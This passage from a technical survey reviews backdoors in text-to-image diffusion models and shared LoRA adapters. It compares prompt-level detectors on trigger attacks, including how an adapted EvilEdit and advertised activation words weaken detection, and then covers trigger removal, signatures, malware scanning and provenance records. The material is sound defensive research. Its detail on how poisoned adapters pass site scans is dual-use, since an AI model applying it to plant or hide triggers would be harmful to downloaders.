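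Many later attacks replace one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged, so the maps stay distinct. When the same team retested T2IShield a year later, both tests had an AUC above 99% for Rickrolling but only 57% and 64% for EvilEdit.

That retest appears in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which looks at how the maps change during denoising. The tokenizer adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and its vector summarises the prompt as a whole. In the early steps, the marker's map usually changes faster than the average map if the prompt is clean, and more slowly if it contains a trigger. The simpler version of the method, DAA-I, adds up the difference over a few steps:

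$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\Big[\lVert M_{\text{end}}^{j+1} - M_{\text{end}}^{j}\rVert_F - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i \neq \text{end}} \lVert M_i^{j+1} - M_i^{j}\rVert_F\Big]$$

Here $M_i^j$ is the map of token $i$ at step $j$, $L$ is the number of tokens, and the double bars denote the size of a change. If the marker's map changes by 0.010 in one step and the others change by 0.012 on average, that step contributes −0.002. A low total suggests a trigger. A more elaborate version, DAA-S, treats the maps as a network in which similar maps influence each other.

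The average AUC over five attacks was 86.2% for DAA-I and 87.7% for DAA-S. Both need only the first few denoising steps, so a check takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield. However, the test favoured the detectors because the researchers chose the steps and thresholds using backdoored models from the same five attacks, which a real defender wouldn't have, and left out triggered prompts that failed to produce the target. A version of EvilEdit adapted to avoid the detector lowered the AUC of DAA-S only from 86.0% to 82.8%, while the attack's own success rate fell from 80% to 56%.

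### Neuron activity

NaviT2I, which Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, looks beyond attention maps to the outputs of layers throughout the denoiser. It blanks out each meaningful word of the prompt in turn and measures how much each layer's output changes:

$$\delta^{(\ell)}(c,c') = \frac{1}{n_\ell}\,\lVert A^{(\ell)}(c) - A^{(\ell)}(c')\rVert_1$$

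$A^{(\ell)}$ is the output of layer $\ell$, and $n_\ell$ is the number of values in it. The full prompt is $c$, and $c'$ is the prompt with one word blanked out. The formula gives the average change per value. (For convolutional layers, the method first averages over positions in the image.) NaviT2I then adds up the changes across layers. Blanking out "street" in a prompt for a street sign has a moderate effect, but blanking out a trigger removes the whole hidden response. NaviT2I flags a prompt if blanking out one of its words causes an unusually large change.

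It does all this in the first denoising step, because the prompt has most influence while the picture is still noise. To show this, Zhai, Li and colleagues switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through generation. The picture followed whichever prompt they had used first, even when the other one controlled more of the steps. The check takes 7% to 14% as long as generating a picture. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, its average AUC across eight attacks was 96.3%.

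A trigger that changes the image only slightly is harder to find this way. Given PoisonLoRA's trigger "sportswear", the model still produces sportswear but adds a logo, so blanking out the word may have much the same effect as in a clean model. This could explain why NaviT2I ranked triggered prompts no better than chance in Liu and Zhang's tests of PoisonLoRA with common words.

### Scaled attention

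Instead of removing words, a detector can disturb how the model divides its attention among them. SET, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* in April, multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax and measures how far the layer's output moves:

$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V, \qquad D(\lambda) = \mathrm{MSE}(R^{\lambda}, R^{1})$$

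MSE is the mean squared difference. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1, and so get 73% and 27% of the attention. Scaling the scores by $\lambda = 0.2$ changes the split to 55% and 45%, while $\lambda = 10$ gives the first word almost all of the attention. The effect on the output depends on the original split and on how different the two words' value vectors are, both of which a backdoor can alter.

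Li, Li and colleagues show that for $\lambda$ close to 1, the average movement is roughly $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$. This distinguishes clean prompts from triggered ones if their values of $\Gamma$ differ, but the proof assumes that they do and doesn't show that a backdoor must cause the difference. Which value is larger depends on the attack. SET therefore learns the normal pattern from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt far from it in any direction, whereas DAA assumes that triggers always lower its score.

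SET had an average AUC of 95.1% over five attacks, and 92.9% on IBA, an attack triggered by sentence structure. In an example from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, "The child drew on big paper at table" is harmless, but "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor. IBA has no single trigger word to blank out, and NaviT2I scored only 54.9% in the same test.

SET's results depend heavily on its settings. The AUC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Observing seven denoising steps instead of five reduced the AUC to 68.3%. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts make the normal region too wide, but it is hard to see why adding 200 would make the detector worse than guessing. The chosen settings may suit these particular tests, and a defender without poisoned prompts would have no way to find the right settings for another model.

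### Departures from normal denoising

Li, Liu and colleagues' detector, NDDL, dates from September 2026 and follows the attention, the latent and the predicted noise together. It summarises each step as a list of numbers $r_t$, such as how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the latent contains. Li, Liu and colleagues train a small network on clean prompts to predict the next list, $\hat r_{t+1}$, from the current one. The error at each step is

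$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\rVert_2^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. The detector averages the error over short windows and uses the worst window as the prompt's score. If the network's normal error is at most $\eta$ and a trigger pushes the process off course by $\delta$, the unsquared error is at least $\lVert\delta\rVert - \eta$. A strong push must show up, but a weak one can be lost in the normal error.

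On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUC ranged from 97.0% to 99.2% across five attacks and was 98.3% for MasqLoRA. All three kinds of measurement were essential. In a test on BadT2I, none exceeded 63% alone, but together they reached 99.2%.

NDDL also has some of the best evidence on newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer model, it detected Rickrolling with an AUC of 92.7%, compared with 82.5% for NaviT2I. Its AUC on PixArt-α, another transformer model, was 91.7%.

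NDDL checks a prompt only after the picture is partly generated, because the middle of the denoising process was the most informative. The host can finish the picture if the prompt passes, but the computation already done is wasted if it fails.

Once NDDL has flagged a prompt, it can look for the trigger by replacing each word with a neutral one, such as "the" or "some", and checking whether the score drops. It recovered the complete trigger in 98.5% of prompts with multi-word triggers (tested using MasqLoRA) and 89.2% of prompts with whole-sentence triggers. A host could use this method to identify the trigger words behind one customer's bad picture and block them for everyone.

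### When only the pictures are available

A company that hosts a model can measure its internal activity, but a customer, such as the shop owner who ordered a backpack model from a fine-tuning service, sees only her prompts and the images that come back. UFID and BlackMirror need only these prompts and images to detect triggers.

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a trigger keeps producing its target when the rest of the input changes. Unusually similar pictures from variations of the same prompt are therefore a sign of a trigger. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' retest, UFID made 15 variations of each prompt, generated a picture for each variation and used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were. This took about 47 seconds per prompt.

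The method works well when the target is one fixed picture, with an AUC of 99.4% for VillanDiffusion. For EvilEdit, the AUC was 53.1%, close to chance. If "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, the pictures can still differ considerably, with the zebra on a sofa in one and in a garden in another. Personalised models probably also cause false alarms, because fifteen pictures of the shop owner's backpack should look alike even without a trigger.

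BlackMirror compares the content of each picture with the request. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, presented it at CVPR 2026. Suppose the prompt is "a cool car on a beach" and the picture shows a cat on a beach:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: car and beach.
2. A model that can interpret images lists the objects in the picture several times, and the program keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists: cat and beach.
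3. The beach is in both lists, so it is safe. The cat is new and the car is missing, so both are suspicious.
4. The program removes safe objects from the prompt and generates more pictures. "A cool car" still produces a cat. An unrequested tree in the first picture would probably not keep coming back.

For each new object $o$, the image-reading model gives a probability $p_i(o)$ that it appears in picture $i$. The object's score is the average over $N$ pictures, and a missing object gets the average probability of its absence:

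$$s_{\text{new}}(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(o), \qquad s_{\text{lost}}(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - p_i(o)\big)$$

Probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97 give the cat a score of 0.94, while 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05 give the tree 0.25. BlackMirror flags the prompt if the highest score exceeds a threshold. It runs similar checks for styles and inserted patches. BlackMirror could miss a hidden change that fits none of these categories, such as a different action between two people.

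BlackMirror suits the shop owner better than UFID because it can detect a partial change and identify the unwanted content. It could also reveal a logo that the service adds by rewriting her prompts. But she has to pay for the extra pictures, so it is practical for spot checks but not for every request. A host can run a fast internal detector on every prompt and use BlackMirror only on the prompts that the detector flags.

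### Fifteen attack settings

In an appendix, Liu and Zhang compare several internal detectors on 15 settings from ten attacks. They also adapt their own scanner, TokenScanner, to check individual prompts. This version measures the adapter's response to each word in the prompt and uses the highest as the prompt's score. For a complete model, it first subtracts the weights of the clean base model, which the defender must have. It takes about a millisecond because it generates no images.

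Each setting had 500 triggered and 500 clean test prompts, plus another 1,000 clean prompts to set the thresholds. In the table, "shared attacks" are those that also appeared in the detector's original paper. That column and the adapter column give averages calculated from Liu and Zhang's individual results. The adapter column covers two versions each of MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA.

| Detector | AUC, original paper | AUC, shared attacks | AUC, all 15 settings | AUC, adapters | Triggered prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged |
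|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenScanner, prompt version | none | none | 99.3% | 97.8% | 95.9% | 3.7% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 77.6% | 68.1% | 10.3% |
| SET | 95.1% | 84.6% | 79.5% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 8.4% |
| DAA-S | 87.7% | 70.4% | 64.3% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 5.4% |
| DAA-I | 86.2% | 71.0% | 62.9% | 52.4% | 11.2% | 5.8% |

Liu and Zhang also tested GrainPS, a method from *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) for finding mismatches between a word's meaning and its effect in cross-attention. GrainPS flagged 36.9% of triggered prompts and 11.1% of clean ones.

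Most of NaviT2I's decline comes from attacks it was not originally tested on. Judging by Zhai's supplement (2025), its original eight tests were two versions each of Rickrolling, BadT2I and VillanDiffusion, plus EvilEdit and Huang and colleagues' method of personalising with the wrong pictures. In Liu and Zhang's tests, NaviT2I did almost as well on these eight as it had in its own paper, but it averaged 78.7% on the other seven settings.

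This doesn't explain the results for DAA, which were also much worse on the shared attacks. Three studies have now tested DAA-S on the same five attacks:

| Attack | Original paper | SET paper | Liu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.8% | 96.0% | 96.9% and 57.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.5% | 82.0% | 73.7% and 85.0% |
| BadT2I | 61.3% | 97.3% | 17.5% and 52.1% |
| EvilEdit | 80.2% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
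| IBA | 97.5% | 78.3% | 82.7% |

Where Liu and Zhang tested two versions of an attack, the table gives both. The 17.5% AUC for BadT2I is far below chance. DAA-S usually scored triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones, the opposite of the pattern DAA is designed to detect. Reversing the score would have produced an AUC of 82.5%, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't know when to do that. The original paper used BadT2I to replace an object, while this version inserts a patch of pixels.

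A detector's threshold determines how many prompts it flags but doesn't affect its AUC. The original DAA thresholds were set using poisoned examples. When Liu and Zhang set thresholds using only clean prompts, as a real defender would have to, DAA-S caught fewer than one in five triggered prompts.

Like the papers on attacks, those on DAA, SET, NDDL and TokenScanner each report the best average for their own method. Results for rival methods can vary widely between papers. NaviT2I's AUC for EvilEdit was 70.8% in the SET paper, 73.4% in Liu and Zhang's comparison and 95.5% in the NDDL paper. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers calculated the figures. In the NDDL paper's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy and AUC are within about one point of each other for every detector, which is unusual. This pattern would make sense if the researchers had calculated AUC from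 yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores.

TokenScanner's 99.3% may therefore fall when others test it. It also has the advantage of comparing the model with a clean base model and examining the parts that these attacks change. It is still the most promising option for an adapter with a known base model, because it is fast and has a large lead over the others. NaviT2I is a reasonable second check, because it flagged 94.6% of triggered prompts on the style version of MasqLoRA, compared with 75.6% for TokenScanner.

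### When the advertised word looks like a trigger

TokenScanner's prompt version flagged only 69.0% of triggered prompts for the object version of MasqLoRA, its lowest rate in any setting. Liu and Zhang attribute both weak MasqLoRA results to the adapters' advertised activation words. Training repeats these words much as it repeats a trigger, so an adapter responds strongly to the words as well as the trigger.

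The comparison's clean prompts for adapters all included the activation word. Suppose ordinary words produce responses of up to 4, the activation word about 10, and the trigger between 9 and 13. If the clean prompts contain only ordinary words, a threshold just above 4 catches every trigger. If they all contain the activation word, the threshold has to be above 10, and the detector misses the weaker triggers. Leaving the activation word out of the clean prompts would allow the lower threshold, but the detector would then flag every customer who used the activation word as intended.

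The PoisonLoRA tests also included activation words, and the detector caught every triggered prompt, presumably because the triggers produced much stronger responses.

Other detectors could make the same mistake. Blanking out "sks" removes the dog that the adapter was made to draw, so NaviT2I may treat the word as a trigger. BlackMirror has a similar difficulty with a word like "f10wer3". The word names no visible object, so whatever character it produces will count as new and keep appearing.

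A host could reduce these false alarms by giving the detector the listing. TokenScanner could ignore the declared activation words when searching for the strongest response. BlackMirror could replace "f10wer3" with the listing's description of the character before comparing the prompt with the picture. The published tests include neither remedy. Both would work poorly for merged adapters, whose listings often omit the activation words of the files merged into them.

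### Removing a trigger

Once someone has found a trigger, the quickest response is to block it in prompts. The block must also cover fragments of the trigger and related words, because many of these also activate the backdoor. *PEPPER* (2025) instead proposes replacing the user's prompt with a longer description that differs in meaning but should produce a similar picture. Swapping in simple synonyms often failed to deactivate backdoors, while longer and more detailed prompts weakened them. Rewriting protects only people who use the host's software, since the model file still contains the backdoor.

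Lowering the adapter's strength is also easy, but it weakens the advertised style too, and some of Chen and colleagues' backdoors still worked well at 0.8.

To repair the file, a defender can edit its weights so that they no longer respond to the trigger. If $c$ is the trigger's vector and $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change to a key or value matrix, linear algebra provides a simple edit:

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \Delta W\left(I - \frac{c\,c^{\top}}{c^{\top}c}\right)$$

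The new matrix gives zero response to $c$. For any other word $x$, the edit subtracts $\Delta W c\,(c^{\top}x)/(c^{\top}c)$, which is small if the vectors for the two words overlap little. The edit therefore suits a secret key with no everyday meaning, but "cool car" and "car" have similar vectors. If their overlap is 0.9, the edit subtracts nine tenths of the trigger's response from every plain "car" prompt and may spoil the cars the adapter generates. Related words that also activate the backdoor would need further edits, and an adapter of rank 16 has only 16 independent directions to remove. The edit also leaves the text encoder unchanged, so it can't fully repair MasqLoRA.

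Further training is a less precise alternative, and ordinary clean data may not be enough. Training on clean data had little effect on BadT2I's patch or the learned token with the hidden teapot, but training that directly contradicted BadT2I's backdoor made the patch fade. It is therefore worth identifying the trigger first, then training on correct pictures of whatever the triggered prompt asks for.

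T2IShield includes a step for reducing a trigger's effect, and Li, Li and colleagues cite two newer methods that make a model unlearn its triggers. They warn that these repairs can lower the quality of ordinary pictures, but give no measurements. Anyone who repairs a model file should therefore compare pictures generated before and after the repair, using the same ordinary prompts and starting noise. They should also test the trigger, parts of it and close variants.

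Repairing a downloaded adapter is rarely worth the effort. A successful repair removes one known trigger, but someone who hid one may have hidden others. Deleting the adapter removes them all and does not reduce the base model's image quality, because the base model's weights were never changed. The user loses only the advertised subject or style, and can often find a similar adapter elsewhere. If the adapter has already been merged into a model, the user needs an unmerged copy of that model to go back to.

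## Checking where an adapter came from

Someone who downloads a replacement for a suspect adapter needs to find out whether the new file is the one its author published, who made it and from what, and whether it behaves as the listing claims. Most checks cover only one of these, so a "verified" badge can be accurate without being evidence against a hidden trigger.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), similarly separates three kinds of claim about a model: integrity claims, which tie it to a fingerprint of its contents; provenance claims, which describe the process and inputs that produced it; and property claims, such as a test score. Every claim comes from a named person or organisation, and users first have to decide whether they trust that source.

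| Check | Is this the published file? | Who made it, and from what? | Does it behave as claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash (a fingerprint of the file) | Yes, if the published hash is genuine | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | Shows who signed it, not what went into it | No |
| Signed training record | Yes, for the file it names | Yes, if the signer is honest | No |
| Ancestry inferred from weights | No | Suggests a likely parent | No |
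| Malware scan | No | No | Finds hostile code only |
| Weight scan or test prompts | No | No | Partly |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single weight in an adapter changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A downloader can compute the file's hash and compare it with the published one. But an intruder who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash published beside it.

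A digital signature solves that problem with a pair of keys. The creator keeps the private key secret and publishes the other:

$$h = H(\text{file}), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, h), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, h, s) = \text{valid or invalid}$$

The creator computes the adapter file's hash $h$ and signs it with a private key to produce the signature $s$. The downloader recomputes $h$ from the received file and uses the public key to check it against $s$. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

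Suppose the maker of the car adapter trains it to draw a cat for "a cool car", then signs the finished file and uploads it. The downloader's hash matches and the signature is valid, because this is exactly the file the maker published, but "a cool car" still produces a cat. The check would detect a backdoor that somebody else added after the signing, but not one that the maker put in before it.

A signature can also expose an impostor. Chen and colleagues describe attackers who offer a poisoned "free version" of a popular paid adapter. The impostor can sign the copy, but not with the original creator's key. The signature helps only users who know that the original creator signs files and who check the signer's name as well as the word "valid".

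A signature also makes it harder for the signer to deny having published a bad file. Under CoSAI's approach, users stop trusting anyone who makes a false claim. Losing that trust is a serious penalty for a company, but a much lighter one for a hobbyist who can open another account in minutes.

### Signing a whole model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for model signatures that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. A model often consists of several files, such as weights, settings and a tokenizer. Signing each one separately would let someone combine genuine files from different versions. With OMS, the creator instead signs a manifest that lists the hash of every file. The signature is stored in its own file, so it works with any weight format.

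OMS accepts several kinds of key. A certificate from a company's own authority lets a user trace the signature to that company. A self-signed certificate is weaker because anyone can make one under any name, but it can still show that two files came from the holder of the same key.

Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to guard a private key for years. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the model's creator or the training program proves its identity through an existing login. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and stores the certificate and signature in a public log. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. A company can also watch the log for models an employee has signed in its name without permission.

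CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and verifying the signature just before the model is loaded. A signature made at upload doesn't protect against an insider who altered the weights between training and upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for models and datasets, that automatically signs each model under the uploader's account during upload. Creators don't have to learn how to sign models, which should help adoption, but the signature identifies only the uploader, who may not have trained the model.

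The shop owner who orders a backpack model from a fine-tuning service would benefit from a signature only if she receives the weights, because otherwise she has no file to hash.

### What the sharing sites display

NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC Catalog with OMS, and has done so since March 2025, according to CoSAI. The sites hobbyists use offer less evidence of where an adapter came from.

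Git, the version-control software behind Hugging Face repositories, lets people submit changes under somebody else's name, according to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*. Hugging Face therefore lets creators sign each change. A change has a "Verified" badge if its signature matches a key on the creator's account, "Unverified" if the check fails, and no status if the creator didn't sign it. Signing is optional, so a missing badge is normal.

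In June 2026 Hugging Face also began to let automated publishing programs prove their identity without a stored access token, according to its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This leaves intruders one less credential to steal, so accounts are less likely to be hijacked, but it doesn't affect what an honest account holder's model contains.

Civitai relies on hashes to identify files. Its guide for programmers, *Model versions*, lists six kinds of hash for each file, along with the results of two security scans, the base model and the activation words, but no creator's signature. A user can submit the hash of a file on their own computer to find the listing it came from, which helps when an adapter's filename is meaningless. The reply also shows whether Civitai has since archived the model or taken it down, so old downloads are worth checking again.

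Some of the six hashes are weaker than others. In Civitai's example, the code called AutoV2 is the first ten hexadecimal digits of the SHA-256 hash. Ten such digits allow about 1.1 trillion values, few enough for a determined attacker to make a different file with the same code. CRC32, another of the six, was designed to catch accidental damage rather than deliberate changes. Comparing the full SHA-256 or BLAKE3 hash is therefore safer. A search that finds no match isn't evidence of tampering, because the file may come from another site or an unpublished version.

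### Files that run code when opened

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding data. Those instructions can call other functions, so just loading the file can run a program the uploader chose. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) warned that people who download models from public sites have little to no protection against malicious pickle files.

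The sites scan files for malware. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the company checks every file each time a creator changes a repository. A file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the lack of a warning doesn't mean that a file passed. The company's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the antivirus program ClamAV looks for known malware but doesn't cover pickle exploits, so a separate scan lists the outside functions that a pickle file would call and highlights suspicious ones. The company calls this "not 100% foolproof". It also uses outside scanners, and its *Third-party scanner* describes one that covers exploits in pickle and in Keras, another model format.

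A format that has no place for instructions is safer. A safetensors file begins with a header of at most 100 megabytes that gives the name, shape and position of each matrix, and the rest is raw numbers. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on the company's site and others.

None of these checks would catch the car adapter, whose backdoor consists only of numbers. Neither Civitai nor Liblib flagged the poisoned adapters that Chen and colleagues uploaded.

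Strict file checks can therefore create too much confidence. Arc en Ciel, a smaller sharing site, blocks every download that has not passed its checks. In October 2026, its *Model Safety & Download Verification* listed 16,064 downloadable versions, all marked "CLEAN" and none in a pickle format. That is a good record on malware, although the figures are the site's own. But "CLEAN" means that a file passed the site's scans and format checks, which the car adapter could also pass.

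### Records of origin

Most of what a downloader knows about an adapter's history comes from its model card, the description its creator writes. Many cards are nearly empty. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about which model they came from. Qiu and colleagues assume that a malicious creator may also hide an adapter's real subject by omitting its activation words or choosing unrepresentative example pictures.

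Even honest records contain mistakes. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, examined public adapters for language models with two simple tests. The declared base model had to match the intended one exactly, and the adapter had to change the model by a noticeable amount:

$$\Big(\sum_{\ell} \lVert s\,B_\ell A_\ell \rVert_F^2\Big)^{1/2} > 1$$

The sum adds the size of the change in every layer $\ell$, and $s$ is the adapter's built-in scale. One adapter advertised for programming scored 0.02, so it had almost no effect. Another was listed for Llama 3.1, although its creator had trained it on Llama 3. In a random sample of 80 adapters, 7.5% passed both tests, and 66% of those that loaded had a base-model mismatch.

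A defective adapter can cause damage that looks like an attack. When Aharon and colleagues included the Llama 3 adapter in a merge, the model's score on a mathematics test fell by 21.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 without the defective adapters. The exact-match rule would be too strict for image models, because hobbyists deliberately use adapters with modified versions of Stable Diffusion. Aharon and colleagues say that their tests don't address backdoors, and a poisoned adapter of ordinary size for the right base model would pass.

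A bill of materials puts the same kind of information into a form that programs can read. SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for listing what a piece of software contains, and Sigstore's signing tool, Cosign, supports both. For an adapter, the list could include the base model, the training program and the hashes of the training pictures. The shop owner could publish the hashes without her photographs, and an auditor who later saw the photographs could confirm that they matched.

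A signed training record also links those inputs to the finished file. It is a provenance claim in CoSAI's sense, and it is as reliable as its signer. A dishonest fine-tuning service could add its own pictures, leave them off the list and sign the result. The record is more convincing if it comes from a separate system that the service's staff can't alter, since an attacker would then have to compromise both the service and that system.

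### How a merge breaks the chain

Suppose a user merges a poisoned oil-painting adapter with a clean anime adapter, signs the result and uploads it. The new file's hash has no visible connection to its parents' hashes. If a site later discovers the poison and removes the oil-painting adapter, it can use that adapter's hash to find exact copies, but not the merged file. The merged file's signature also remains valid.

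CoSAI proposes chaining signatures, so that anyone who makes a new model from existing ones verifies the originals and passes on their details. For the merged adapter, the record would need to include the hash and strength of each parent. A site could then search for every file that descends from the oil-painting adapter, including merges of merges. The chain will have a gap wherever someone doesn't keep a record, which will happen often on a hobbyist site.

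Merging has one advantage over training here, because it is simple arithmetic that others can repeat. If a listing names two parents with strengths $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, anyone who has all three files can calculate what is left over:

$$R = \Delta W_{\text{merged}} - \alpha_1\,\Delta W_1 - \alpha_2\,\Delta W_2$$

If the record is complete, the remainder $R$ is zero apart from rounding error. If the uploader also added an undeclared adapter of rank 16, $R$ has a rank of at most 16, and a weight scan could examine it separately from the declared parents. Some merging programs compress their output, which would make $R$ nonzero even for files with complete records, and $R$ can't be calculated if a parent is no longer available. No published test shows how well this method would work on real merges, but a site that already stores the parents could try it with little extra work.

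### Working out ancestry from the weights

When there is no record, the weights themselves contain clues. Horwitz and colleagues reconstruct a family tree from a collection of complete models, each of which has one parent. Further training usually moves a model's weights only a little, so close relatives have similar weights. For models made with LoRA, a better measure is the rank of the difference between two models $u$ and $v$ in each layer:

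$$d(u,v) = \max_{\ell}\; \mathrm{rank}(u_\ell - v_\ell)$$

If two people add adapters of rank 4 and rank 16 to the same base model, their models differ from the base by ranks of up to 4 and 16, and from each other by a rank of up to 20. The two smallest differences are both with the base, which identifies it as the common parent.

The distance between two models doesn't show which came first. To work out the order, Horwitz and colleagues use a statistic called kurtosis to measure how many weights lie unusually far from the average. General training on broad data tends to increase kurtosis, while specialising a model on a narrow subject tends to reduce it. An algorithm then chooses the set of parent-child links with the lowest total distance, adding a penalty for links that seem to point the wrong way.

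In one tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights correlated at 0.99 with the number of generations between them. If the inferred parent differs from the one in a checkpoint's listing, that is a good reason to question the uploader, but it doesn't prove the listing is false, because the kurtosis test can mistake a child for its parent. The method also can't represent merged models correctly, because it assigns each model only one parent. This is a severe limitation on sites where people merge models constantly.

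*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which language models were fine-tuned from which without using their weights. It measures the probability that a model assigns to chosen pieces of text. This works because when a fine-tuned model is trained further, the new model keeps some of the fit to the earlier training examples. One of the paper's two methods recovered ancestry better than any competing method on a benchmark of 25 trees. An image generator doesn't assign probabilities to text in this way. Its error in estimating noise might be a substitute, but a customer who receives only finished pictures can't measure that error.

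### Watermarks that trace a file

Hashes stop being useful once somebody edits a file or deletes it and keeps only the pictures. A watermark is meant to survive in the pictures. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Catch You Everything Everywhere*, designed one for learned tokens, which they call concept watermarking. The aim is to find out which downloader misused a token:

1. The owner makes many versions of the token, each with a different hidden serial number.
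2. The sharing site gives each user a different version and records who received which.
3. If a harmful picture appears, a decoder reads the serial number from it.
4. The site looks up the user who downloaded that version.

Feng and colleagues tried watermarking the training pictures with three standard techniques, but all of them failed completely. The learned token captured the subject but not the mark. They instead trained one network to write the serial number into the token and another, the decoder, to read it from generated pictures. During training, they ran the image generator between the two networks so that the pair could learn a mark that survives different prompts and sampling settings. They also trained the decoder not to find serial numbers in unmarked pictures, since a false match would implicate an innocent user.

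A correct match identifies the account that downloaded the token, but the account holder may have passed the file to someone else. The scheme also complicates hash checks. If every user gets a different file, a single published hash can't match them all, so the token's owner or the site has to sign each version.

Adapter watermarks such as LoRA-Key and AuthenLoRA can help creators show that a stolen file is theirs, but a malicious creator could add one just to look trustworthy.

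### Ownership marks that look like backdoors

Some ownership marks work only when the owner types a secret phrase. Feng and colleagues list this as one of the main ways to protect a diffusion model. The owner trains the model on special pairs of text and pictures, and can later show that a suspected copy gives the same strange response. Technically, this is a backdoor. A weight scan that finds the phrase can't distinguish an owner's mark from an attacker's trigger, and the same problem arises with triggers that creators add to censor misuse.

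The owner can't simply declare the phrase in the listing, as the creator of a censorship trigger could, because a thief who knows it can train it away. One solution would be a sealed declaration. When uploading the adapter, the owner publishes only a hash:

$$h = H(\text{trigger},\ \text{target},\ \text{random number})$$

If a scanner later flags a word, the owner privately gives the site's reviewer all three items. The reviewer recomputes $h$ and, if it matches, knows that the owner declared this trigger at upload rather than inventing an excuse later. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the trigger by hashing every word in the dictionary. OMS has an optional section for custom annotations that could hold $h$, although Maruseac and colleagues said support for it was still to come.

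A declared trigger may still be harmful, so the reviewer has to generate pictures with it and check that they show the declared mark and not, for example, a phishing link. The reviewer should treat any other unexplained trigger in the same file as undeclared, because an attacker could declare one harmless mark to distract from a second.

### Limiting misuse of a shared adapter

An honest creator who publishes an adapter of their own face may worry less about theft than about what strangers will do with it. In tests on Civitai's image generator, *LoRAShield* found that ordinary adapters could produce content that the site says it prevents. It proposes that the owner name unwanted subjects before publication, and that the site edit the adapter so that it can't be combined with them.

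The method needs no training pictures. If $c_t$ is the vector of a forbidden word, $c$ the vector of a harmless substitute and $\Delta\hat W$ the edited adapter, it reduces two losses:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (W+\alpha\Delta\hat W)\,c_t - (W+\alpha\Delta W)\,c \rVert_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{pre}} = \lVert \Delta\hat W - \Delta W \rVert_2^2$$

The edit makes the cross-attention layers respond to a forbidden word as they would to a substitute. It also keeps the adapter close to the original so that it can still generate its normal subject. A further step extends the block to related wording. One edit takes about 14 seconds, while the listed methods for removing a concept from a complete model take between 350 and 29,700 seconds.

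The protection depends on keeping the unedited file private. A user can also load a second adapter that supplies the forbidden content, an attack that *LoRAShield* anticipates. And as with EvilEdit, the edit makes one word act like another, so it may look like a backdoor. Setting the first loss to zero gives

$$\alpha\,\Delta\hat W c_t = \alpha\,\Delta W c + W(c - c_t)$$

The last term can be large when the two words have different meanings. The edited adapter would then respond strongly to the forbidden word, which is the pattern TokenScanner looks for. The edit also changes the file's hash, which invalidates the owner's signature. A site that offers this service should therefore sign the edited version itself and record the original hash and the words it blocked.

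### What guidance asks for, and what sites do

In *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, the University of Oxford tells staff to confirm that the publisher is real, compare checksums with the original source, prefer safetensors, scan files before loading them, and validate how a model behaves. CoSAI says users should also check signatures against a written policy that states whose models they accept.

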